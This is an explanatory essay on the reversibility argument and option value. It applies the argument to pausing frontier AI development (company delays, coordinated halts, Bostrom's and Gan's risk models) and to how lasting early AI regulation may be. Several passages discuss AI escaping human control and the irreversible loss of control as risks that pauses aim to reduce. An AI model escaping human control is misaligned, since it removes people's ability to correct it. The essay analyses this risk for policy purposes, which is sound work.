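People who reject a change because it is hard to undo should also ask whether the opposite change would be hard to undo, and whether they will lose options anyway if they change nothing. The second question is useful when a choice has no obvious opposite, as with felling an ancient tree.

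Suppose a party on the left invites a campaigning movement with no party affiliation to form an alliance. The movement's members object that the alliance would be hard to undo. An alliance with the right would be just as hard to undo, but if the movement stays neutral, it can still join either side next year. The members can therefore explain why they reject a change in either direction, because neutrality keeps more options open than an alliance with either side.

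Anyone who appeals to reversibility should also check that the expected benefit of waiting exceeds the expected loss. Suppose waiting a year would lose the movement £30,000 worth of influence, but working informally with both parties during that year would show whether an alliance would be a mistake. If there is a 30% chance that it would be, and getting out of it would cost £400,000, waiting avoids an expected loss of £120,000, so the appeal passes this check. The appeal would be weaker if the party wanted an answer before an election and would never ask again, because staying neutral would then also close an option.

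Suppose a parish council keeps ten sheep on a meadow where rare orchids grow. An ecologist proposes twenty. The council refuses because the extra sheep might destroy the orchids, which nobody could bring back. It doesn't want five sheep either, since hawthorn bushes would then spread and shade the orchids out. The council says ten is the safe number because a change in either direction could do permanent damage.

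Hawthorn is spreading across the meadow by half a hectare a year. With only ten sheep grazing, it will cover the whole meadow in ten years, and the orchids will be gone. The council has kept the flock at ten on the assumption that this would keep the meadow the same. It could instead put extra sheep on one fenced hectare for a season, count the orchids, and remove the sheep in an afternoon if the orchids declined. Even if the trial killed every orchid on that hectare, four fifths of the meadow would be unaffected, so reversibility doesn't justify keeping the flock at ten.

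| | Movement | Meadow |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed change | Join the left: hard to undo | Add sheep on one hectare: easy to stop, with limited damage |
| Opposite change | Join the right: hard to undo | Remove sheep: hawthorn spreads faster |
| Carry on as now | Both alliances remain possible | The orchids disappear within ten years |

The council had a reasonable concern about overgrazing, but it compared the proposal with a meadow that would stay as it was. Its baseline, like the one used for the harbour that was filling with silt, left out what would happen if nobody acted.

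### Why the status quo is often easier to leave

Even people with no bias may find that the reversibility rule usually favours the status quo. Schubert and Garfinkel give a reason in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*. Suppose one of two strategies is much easier to abandon than the other. People following the easier one may seriously discuss switching, but people following the other rarely will, because switching would be too difficult. So in most of the choices people debate, the status quo is the easier state to leave.

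If a committee used the rule on a hundred proposals and rejected eighty, that would not show that the rule was biased, because most of the proposals would have been for changes that were easier to make than to undo. Schubert and Garfinkel add that people usually know less about strategies that are hard to reverse, because they haven't tried them. If so, the effects of these changes also tend to be uncertain, which strengthens the case for waiting. There are exceptions, such as a career that is hard to leave but easy to learn about from people who already have it.

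This claim is about which choices people discuss, and it doesn't mean that most existing arrangements are easy to leave. Schubert and Garfinkel's account of social movements suggests that most old ones are hard to leave. If a movement keeps getting chances to take a step it can't reverse, and the probability of taking it never falls below some minimum above zero, it will almost certainly take the step eventually. With a 2% chance each year, the probability that it hasn't taken the step after n years is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 36% after fifty years and 13% after a hundred.

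An arrangement may have lasted a long time because people can't easily get out of it, so its age doesn't show that keeping it leaves options open. The rule is also less likely to help people in such an arrangement, because they may have stopped asking whether to leave. Schubert and Garfinkel note that their analysis also covers cases where the status quo isn't the more reversible option, so it doesn't require people to protect whatever exists.

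### Can it be rational to prefer what exists?

Bostrom and Ord call a preference for the status quo a bias only when it is irrational. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, uses "status quo bias" for any tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, and argues that this tendency is sometimes fully rational.

Nebel first considers theories on which all our reasons come from our own preferences. Defenders of these theories might call status quo bias irrational because better-informed people would not have it, but people often show it when they know as much about the alternatives as about the status quo. Defenders might instead call the bias arbitrary. Nebel replies that a preference is arbitrary in the relevant sense when nothing about its object counts in favour of it, and on these theories objects never give us reasons of that kind.

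Nebel's own defence uses the philosopher G. A. Cohen's principle that we have a reason to preserve valuable things that exist, even if we could replace them with things of equal or greater value. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Job still has reason to regret losing the first ones, because the new children don't replace them. Cohen thought people could value a painting, a tradition or a university in a similar way.

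Someone who accepts this principle can pass the reversal test more often. For example, they can say that making people either more or less intelligent would destroy something valuable in our present way of life. Nebel thinks this is a reason to keep the status quo, but that the benefits of higher intelligence may outweigh it.

The principle doesn't justify every attachment to what exists. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to make Britain drive on the right, with every road sign reversed and every driver already used to the change. Many people would say Parliament has no reason to prefer the left just because people drive there now. Driving on the left isn't valuable for its own sake, and the genie has removed the burdens of switching.

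Cohen's reason resembles Sunstein's concern about distinctive losses, and neither depends on option value. People who want to keep an ancient yew because of its age should say so, since promising more research won't address their objection.

Nebel also warns that people may use the principle too often, or as an excuse. It gives no reason to preserve injustice or harm, and Nebel thinks these usually matter more than keeping valuable things. The reversibility rule can also favour changing the status quo, as it would have in Kilwa. After the biofuel company there went bankrupt, the Tanzanian state owned the villagers' former land. If Parliament had returned it, a later government could have reversed that decision more easily than the villagers could have recovered land leased to another investor.

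## Does pausing frontier AI development keep options open?

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, but that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow the whole industry. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

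The ability to pause later clearly adds an option, provided nobody misuses it. It is less clear that pausing now adds one, partly because people use "pause" to mean at least four different things.

### Four kinds of pause

A single company can delay a training run, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did in November 2026. It can lift the delay whenever it likes, but its rivals keep training in the meantime. Nick Bostrom considers a similar case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a paper about AI far more capable than people. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up.

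Several developers or governments can also agree to halt until a fixed date, after which the halt lapses unless they renew it. Bostrom imagines the United States and China, nearly level in AI development, suspending large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors to check that their biggest AI centres are idle. The parties can do safety research during the halt, but factories may keep making chips and researchers may keep finding better algorithms.

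A third kind of halt lasts until AI meets some condition. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until security and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) are much better. Whoever judges whether the condition is met can lift this kind of halt, but the Statement doesn't specify who that would be.

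Finally, governments could ban advanced AI with no end date. Bostrom cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes a global ban that also covers the computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. Their proposed treaty would last indefinitely, though Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China are both possible (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, 2026).

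| Kind of pause | Who can lift it | What may change meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| One company delays one training run | The company | Rivals catch up, and the company's other research continues |
| Coordinated halt with an end date | It lapses unless the parties renew it | Chips and algorithms improve, and outsiders catch up |
| Halt until a safety condition is met | Whoever judges the condition | The same changes, for an unknown length of time |
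| Indefinite ban | The governments that agreed to it | Researchers move to other fields, and people get used to the ban |

### Six weeks and fourteen days

In an essay on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay to pretraining, the first large stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the relevant paragraph. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it had at the time, so it put off pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. No security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Amodei was prepared to extend it if necessary.

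Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

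These measures may delay dangerous capabilities very little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

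The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to each new model. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Like Lifland, Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result isn't independent support for Lifland's.

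Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, multiplies a 14-day wait by six generations of models to get 84 days. This assumes no progress during each wait, which Häggström calls optimistic. Even 84 days is far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei (2026) had said in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, could greatly reduce the risk.

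In the November essay, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a company can give up much of its lead without having much effect on when somebody builds a dangerous system.

A short delay can also preserve the option of withdrawing a model later. If Anthropic trained a model before it could secure the weights (the model's trained parameters), a thief might copy them, and nobody could be sure of recovering every copy. Improving security first reduces that risk, but the delay helps only if security has actually improved by the time training begins.

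Whether a pause delays anything also depends on what the company would have done otherwise. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might have spent those weeks on the later stages of training other models anyway, in which case it has delayed nothing. Another commenter, Jacob Young, thought someone inside the company would expose such a trick. Outside evaluators with employee-like access, which Amodei has proposed for all frontier companies, would be a better check than hoping for a whistleblower.

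### What a pause keeps open

A company that puts off training a model can still train it next month. If it trains the model now, the company can delete it later, but its researchers will remember which methods worked. Once they publish those methods, nobody can take them back. If the model escapes human control, people may lose the ability to correct this mistake or any other.

Waiting has option value only if people learn something useful in the meantime. Amodei wrote in September that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models at the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are much more informative.

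In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates how much waiting might achieve. In the main scenario, which uses judgements by the AI Futures Project, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything. If development proceeds at full speed, the chance of an irreversible loss of human control during that time is 75%.

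A developer could instead spend the first year entirely on safety research. Because its computing power keeps growing, it could then follow the original path a year late with a smaller share of that power, and use the rest for more safety research. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 8%, even if safety research were only 69% as productive as the scenario assumes. But customers would get no service until month 30.

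If safety research is less than about 57% as productive as assumed, every policy in the model either lets the danger reach the chosen limit of about 5% a month or delays development by more than a year. Gan says that nobody has measured this productivity and that the scenario's numbers are judgements. The model is therefore better for showing what the results of a pause depend on than for predicting them.

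Lifland proposes a pause that people could end if it failed. The United States would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead, so the initial pause is mainly a way to reach a longer agreement.

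### How a pause can close options

Bostrom warns that people could extend a brief moratorium repeatedly until it became a permanent ban in practice. One reason is that people often give immediate dangers more weight than distant ones. A swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water may decide "not yet" each time the moment comes. Another is that the people in charge may always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. When they grow old, their replacements have the same reason to delay. As with the fish farm, waiting is worth less the more likely it is to become permanent.

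The danger that a pause will be hard to end is small when only one company pauses, because competitors will probably carry on. It is greatest under a strictly enforced worldwide ban, which leaves nowhere for development to continue. But a ban with gaps may send the work to secret programmes or to countries that refuse to join, so the strict enforcement and worldwide coverage that make a pause effective can also make it harder to end.

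Chips and algorithms can also improve during a pause. Some people fear that developers will then use this stored-up potential, or "overhang", to advance much faster after the pause than they would have without one. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a developer that waits a year has four times as much.

In Gan's model, the overhang does not always make things worse. Gan separates the danger of running an existing AI system, which builds up over time, from the danger of creating a stronger one, which builds up with each advance. Even if people learn nothing from safety research, a year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%. The early system is fairly safe to run during the pause, and developers later spend less time with each of the more dangerous ones. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because people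 spend the extra year with a more dangerous system.

That result assumes that going faster doesn't make each advance more dangerous. If it does, even an early pause could increase the risk. A ban on chipmaking and algorithm research would limit the overhang, but it would also make the pause more expensive to reverse, since people would have to rebuild factories and retrain researchers.

Another objection is that a pause may let someone else take the lead. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading one stopped. The leader could then lift its pause, but that would not restore its lead. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gives this as one reason that a full stop or pause is both infeasible and undesirable. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, although Anthropic would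 stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. Whether that is right depends mainly on how much more dangerous those rivals are. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrated the case against stopping alone by supposing things have about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads and 60% if another company does. If the chance were 60% in both cases, Anthropic could drop out without making a good outcome less likely, and its example might persuade others to slow down.

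### People who die waiting

Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Superintelligence might prevent many of these deaths, and nobody can bring back those who die before it arrives. If it prevented all of them as soon as it arrived, a week's delay would mean about 1.2 million more deaths. Bostrom therefore compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness.

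In Bostrom's simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If developing it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. But the choice is between building superintelligence immediately and never building it, and people could also wait until it was safer. Bostrom's next model asks how long they should wait. The best delay in years is:

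t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the chance of catastrophe today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before superintelligence, or 1/40, and m₁ afterwards, or 1/1,400. If the fraction in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. With an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay | Risk when launched |
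|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Long delays make the most sense when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very slowly, waiting is pointless, and if it improves very quickly, a short wait is enough.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers can test the finished system. In many versions of his model, the best policy is therefore to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Christiano and Lifland want to stop sooner. Bostrom's plan keeps an option open only if developers can contain the finished system and are still willing to wait when competitors are close behind. Bostrom acknowledges that strong competition leaves a single developer less room to pause alone.

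The model also includes only the interests of people who already exist. Accepting a 19% risk of killing everyone may increase their average life expectancy, but it also risks preventing every later generation from existing. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out, and notes that very long delays can be best for someone who gives future people equal weight, if the delays reduce the risk of extinction.

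In the forum discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter objected that people care about things besides the length and quality of their lives, such as the world not ending. Bostrom agreed that they do. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the position in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances.

A delay could also lead to deaths if it left people without AI's help against other threats. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce the total risk to humanity if the risk from AI is large compared with other risks, such as synthetic biology, and to increase it if the risk from AI is comparatively small.

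### A pause that scientists lifted

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The scientists feared the altered bacteria might escape and spread disease.

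The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year, which gave scientists a deadline for deciding whether to keep waiting. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated danger, such as using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. They advised holding off on the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as researchers gained experience.

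The recombinant DNA moratorium shows that a pause in research can end and that scientists can use the time to work out safer methods, but not how often this happens. Berg and his colleagues also had advantages that AI developers don't. The field was small, most of the scientists worked in universities, and the moratorium covered only some experiments. Commercial pressure was weak because Genentech, which began the biotechnology industry, wasn't founded until 1976. Waiting a year also didn't leave laboratories with four times as much equipment, whereas AI developers could resume work with far more computing power.

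Around the time of the Asilomar agreement on genetic engineering research, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, an organisation that secretly developed biological weapons and later used genetic engineering. The agreement was a voluntary one among scientists who published their work, so it could not have stopped Biopreparat. An AI pause meant to restrain rival governments would need inspections, which the Asilomar agreement did not include.

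A pause with a fixed end date may expire before anyone has learned enough, while one that depends on a consensus may never end. AI developers could reduce both risks by setting a date to review the evidence and naming a group that must then decide whether to extend the pause.

### Would those who oppose slowing down also oppose speeding up?

The reversal test applies to the pace of AI development, since people can raise or lower it. Someone who rejects both slowing down and speeding up needs a reason to think the present pace is about right.

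People who want AI development to continue at its current pace first have to say which pace they mean. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If progress is accelerating, keeping this month's pace would mean slowing down compared with what would otherwise happen. Someone who wants to leave things alone is therefore accepting a faster pace next year, and should be able to defend it.

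Industry leaders disagreed about Amodei's September proposal. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported slowing down, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dissented. A dissenter passes the test if they would welcome faster progress, but one who would also reject speeding up needs to explain why the present pace is better than either alternative. They might say that companies and governments have adapted to it, but that defence is weak if the pace keeps changing.

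Bostrom passes the test by treating the pace before the finished system exists and the pace afterwards as separate parameters. Many versions of his model favour going faster before and slower after. Amodei argues against both a halt and unrestrained speed. His reasons explain why some intermediate pace might be best, but not why it should be the pace that a 14-day wait would produce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts more than argues that careful work can make the risks of AI very small. If careful work can't do this, the best pace may be much slower.

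The test applies to supporters of a pause as well. Suppose someone wants to stop at today's level of capability but wouldn't want to return to the models of 2023. They need to explain why they would stop here. Without claiming that today's level is the best one, they could answer that today's models seem manageable, while the next ones might do irreparable damage, and that a pause gives researchers time to find out whether they would. This is a good answer if they can name results that would persuade them to resume. If they would refuse to build superintelligence whatever the research showed, they need to defend a permanent ban on other grounds.

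## How hard are early AI rules to undo?

Governments could impose a pause by law, but most AI rules so far require much less, such as safety plans or warnings to users. A legislature can repeal a rule it has passed, but some rules stay in force for decades after the reasons for them are gone. Critics of early AI regulation fear that a badly designed law would also last too long.

### Steering a technology before anyone understands it

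Advocates of early rules often appeal to Collingridge's dilemma. David Collingridge wrote in 1980 that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025), and that by the time people see the need, change has become expensive. Bergen applied the dilemma to nuclear power.

The dilemma is a reason to act early, but people who write a rule early know little about what they are regulating. If the rule then becomes hard to change, it replaces one kind of lock-in with another.

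Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome, and favoured controls that people can adapt as evidence comes in. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out. Legislators can keep regulation flexible, or researchers can try to predict early which futures a technology might lead to, with and without rules. Flexibility may not be enough if the technology develops faster than legislators act, a difficulty that *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) discusses as the "pacing problem".

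### How a rule becomes hard to repeal

Suppose a state requires AI developers to test their models every year and publish the results in a set format. Ten companies each spend $3 million on staff and software to comply, and then $200,000 a year. Repeal would save each company $200,000 a year but would not return the $3 million, which is a sunk cost of the kind Pindyck studied. While the rule stands, any new competitor must also spend the $3 million, so the ten companies may come to prefer a rule they once opposed.

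The state also opens an office to read the reports, and new firms start selling the tests. Staff at both would lose work if the legislature repealed the rule, so they have a stronger reason than most voters to write to legislators about it.

Other states may copy an early AI rule's definitions. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, studied how 602 policies spread over seven decades and found that closeness between states best predicted the spread from 1950 to 2000. If five states copy one state's definition of "frontier model" and that state later repeals its law, companies will still have to follow the definition in the other five.

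Court rulings also make early AI rules harder to undo. Once judges have decided what counts as a test, companies write contracts that rely on that decision, and a legislature that changes the rule's wording reopens questions that had seemed settled.

Finally, a minority may be able to block repeal. In the European Union, most laws need the support of at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the population. Repealing a law takes a new law, so four countries with more than 35% of the population between them can keep an old one in place after most governments have stopped supporting it.

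None of this requires the rule to work. The office needs as many people to read useless reports as useful ones.

### When there is no rule

A lack of rules can become entrenched in much the same way. *The missing link in nanomaterials governance* (2009) lists what makes a technology hard to redirect: investments, infrastructure, institutional commitments, routines and users' habits. All of these can build up around an unregulated product.

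Suppose the state had required no tests, and 200 hospitals had arranged their record-keeping around one company's model. If legislators wanted tests five years later, they would have to exempt the model or risk making the hospitals replace it. They would also have less evidence, because nobody had to record how the early versions failed.

Partial rules can have a similar effect. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes expensive, long-lived AI infrastructure as a source of lock-in. It also uses "governance lock-in" to describe regulators' narrow focus on AI's direct environmental effects rather than its effects on the industries that use it.

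A legislature that waits to regulate an industry can't assume it will face the same choice later, because the industry will keep changing in the meantime.

### What happened after close votes

Famous examples of long-lasting laws are weak evidence, because people forget the laws that disappeared. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) describes a better sample, which the economist Zach Freitas-Groff assembled. The sample covers more than 800 state policies that US voters have decided in close referendums since 1900.

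Freitas-Groff looked only at votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Comparing all the policies that passed with all those that failed would be misleading, because popular policies are more likely both to pass and to last. A proposal that gets 50.4% of the vote is probably much like one that gets 49.6%, so if many more of the narrow winners are in force decades later, the vote itself is the likely cause. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

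Passing a referendum made the policy about 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed.

These results support the fear that a mistaken rule will last. But more than 60% of the policies that narrowly failed were still not in force a century later, so a mistaken decision not to regulate also tends to last.

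Freitas-Groff argues that this persistence arises mainly because people care about an issue around the time of the vote and then stop thinking about it. The study found no evidence that policies created their own support over time. This counts against the story about the ten companies and the testing firms, at least for the kinds of question that states put to voters.

AI rules may persist less than these policies did. Policies persisted less when they directly affected more people or got more news coverage before the vote. Bills that failed in Congress also often passed later in a weaker form, which suggests that policies persist less when there is more room to negotiate. AI gets a lot of news coverage, and AI rules contain many dates and thresholds to negotiate.

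*The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) used the same method on local votes about conserving land. Places where a referendum narrowly failed later held about 0.5 more referendums, and passed about 0.28 more, than places where one narrowly passed. Campaigners who lost often tried again and won, so a rejection is easier to reverse if someone keeps bringing the proposal back.

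### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European law on genetically modified crops shows that a rule can persist even when people keep paying attention to it. In 1990 the European Community defined a genetically modified organism as one whose genetic material people have altered in a way that does not occur naturally, and it required approval to plant or sell one.

The EU stopped approving new genetically modified organisms in October 1998. The following June, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until there were rules on labelling and tracing these products. The freeze held without a law because a minority of governments withheld their votes and the European Commission, the EU's executive, did not push approvals through without them.

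The EU adopted the labelling and tracing rules in 2003, and in May 2004 the Commission approved a type of sweet corn for sale as food. The freeze had lasted more than five years and ended much as its supporters had said it would. But ending it did not restore the situation of 1998. Over the next two decades, the only modified crop EU farmers grew on a large scale was a maize approved before the freeze. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States. Governments kept disagreeing about new crops, and in 2015 the EU let each of them ban cultivation on its own territory.

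In 2012 researchers introduced CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that can make small changes like those that arise in ordinary breeding. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants produced with new techniques of this kind fell under existing law, a 2001 directive that had kept the 1990 definition almost unchanged.

Reform took another eight years. Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December 2025, and Parliament adopted it on 17 June 2026. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) explains that the reform divides the new plants into two categories, and Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* gives the details. Regulators will treat plants as conventional if they have only a few changes that could have come from ordinary breeding. Plants with more complex changes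 stay under the strict rules, as do plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides.

Even under this reform, governments may ban the growing of plants in the stricter category, according to the IP Helpdesk (2026), an EU advice service. It says the new framework should apply from mid-2028. By then, the 1990 definition will be 38 years old and still in use for many plants.

The final vote also shows how procedure can protect whichever text is being voted on. Seed Today's *European Parliament clears path for new genomic techniques regulation* reports that there was not enough support in Parliament to alter or reject the deal. At that stage, an amendment needs a majority of all members, not just of those who vote. Tightening the new rules later will require a new proposal from the Commission.

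Critics of AI regulation can cite this history as a warning, but it is one case, and people remember it because it is extreme. The strict law also lasted partly because many Europeans still distrusted modified food and wanted the law kept, so its survival doesn't by itself show that it was hard to undo.

### Eight months to change the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has so far been much easier to change. It sets the strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025. They took effect as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

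| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Bans on "nudifying" tools and on using AI to make child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |

Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). A practical reason for delay was that the official technical standards weren't ready. Companies that follow these standards can presume that they comply with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

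Legislators postponed duties that had not yet begun and added two bans. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, points out that they rolled back nothing already in force. We would expect this if rules lock in, since fewer people depend on a duty that nobody has to meet yet. But it is weak evidence of lock-in, because legislators may have had fewer complaints about the rules already in force.

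Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they only bought time. On this view, the Act's requirements for companies that build high-risk systems are too demanding, and postponing them doesn't fix that. If so, legislators have easily delayed the requirements but haven't yet shown that they can change them. Changing them may be harder after December 2027, when more companies will have paid to comply.

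Colorado went further with its 2024 AI Act, which set duties for companies whose systems help make important decisions about people. Legislators postponed these duties, then replaced the law in May 2026 before the duties had begun. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) describes the replacement as based on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law removed many safety and testing requirements.

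### Revoking a text and undoing its effects

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. One provision had required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If reversal only requires restoring the earlier legal text, few public acts are easier to reverse than an executive order, because a president can revoke one with a signature.

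Undoing the effects of Biden's order took more work than revoking it. Revocation had not cancelled everything done under the order, so three days later Trump signed another one telling officials to find actions taken under Biden's order and suspend, revise or cancel those that conflicted with the new policy. In April 2025, the White House budget office replaced its guidance to federal agencies on using AI, but kept the chief AI officers that agencies had appointed under Biden.

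The 10²⁶ threshold also remained in use after Biden's order lost its force. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law passed later in 2025, uses the same figure to define a frontier model, so it helps determine which companies the law covers.

Reinstating a rule can leave gaps too. A later president could restore the reporting requirement in a day, but the government would still lack the reports companies would have filed in the meantime, and officials would already have made decisions that those reports would have changed.

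### Three state laws and an accord

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing serious risks. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The White House accord of September 2026 consists of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors.

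| Rule | Who can end it | What may stand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | State legislature and governor, or Congress | Overriding a governor's veto takes two thirds of each chamber |
| RAISE Act, New York | State legislature and governor, or Congress | Overriding a governor's veto takes two thirds of each chamber |
| SB 315, Illinois | State legislature and governor, or Congress | Overriding a veto takes three fifths of each chamber, and auditors may oppose repeal |
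| White House accord | Any company can withdraw, and the president can abandon it | Bad publicity and political pressure |

The accord is the easiest to end, which makes it the safest to try on a simple reading of the reversibility rule, but the regulated companies are the wrong party to hold the power to undo it. A company can leave just when keeping its commitment becomes expensive, which may be when the public most needs the company to keep it.

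The three state laws are also less secure than their repeal procedures suggest, because Congress could override all of them with one statute. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported on one attempt in November 2025. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July to drop an earlier proposal, a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. In December, Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Federal Trade Commission later proposed a statement that federal rules could displace laws like Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast noted at the end of November 2026 that none of the main attempts over the past year had been a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law alone.

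Attempts to undo an AI rule may have effects even without the force of law. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged Colorado's AI law in court, and the state rewrote it before any judge had ruled. The lawsuits may have sped up the change, although legislators had already postponed the law once.

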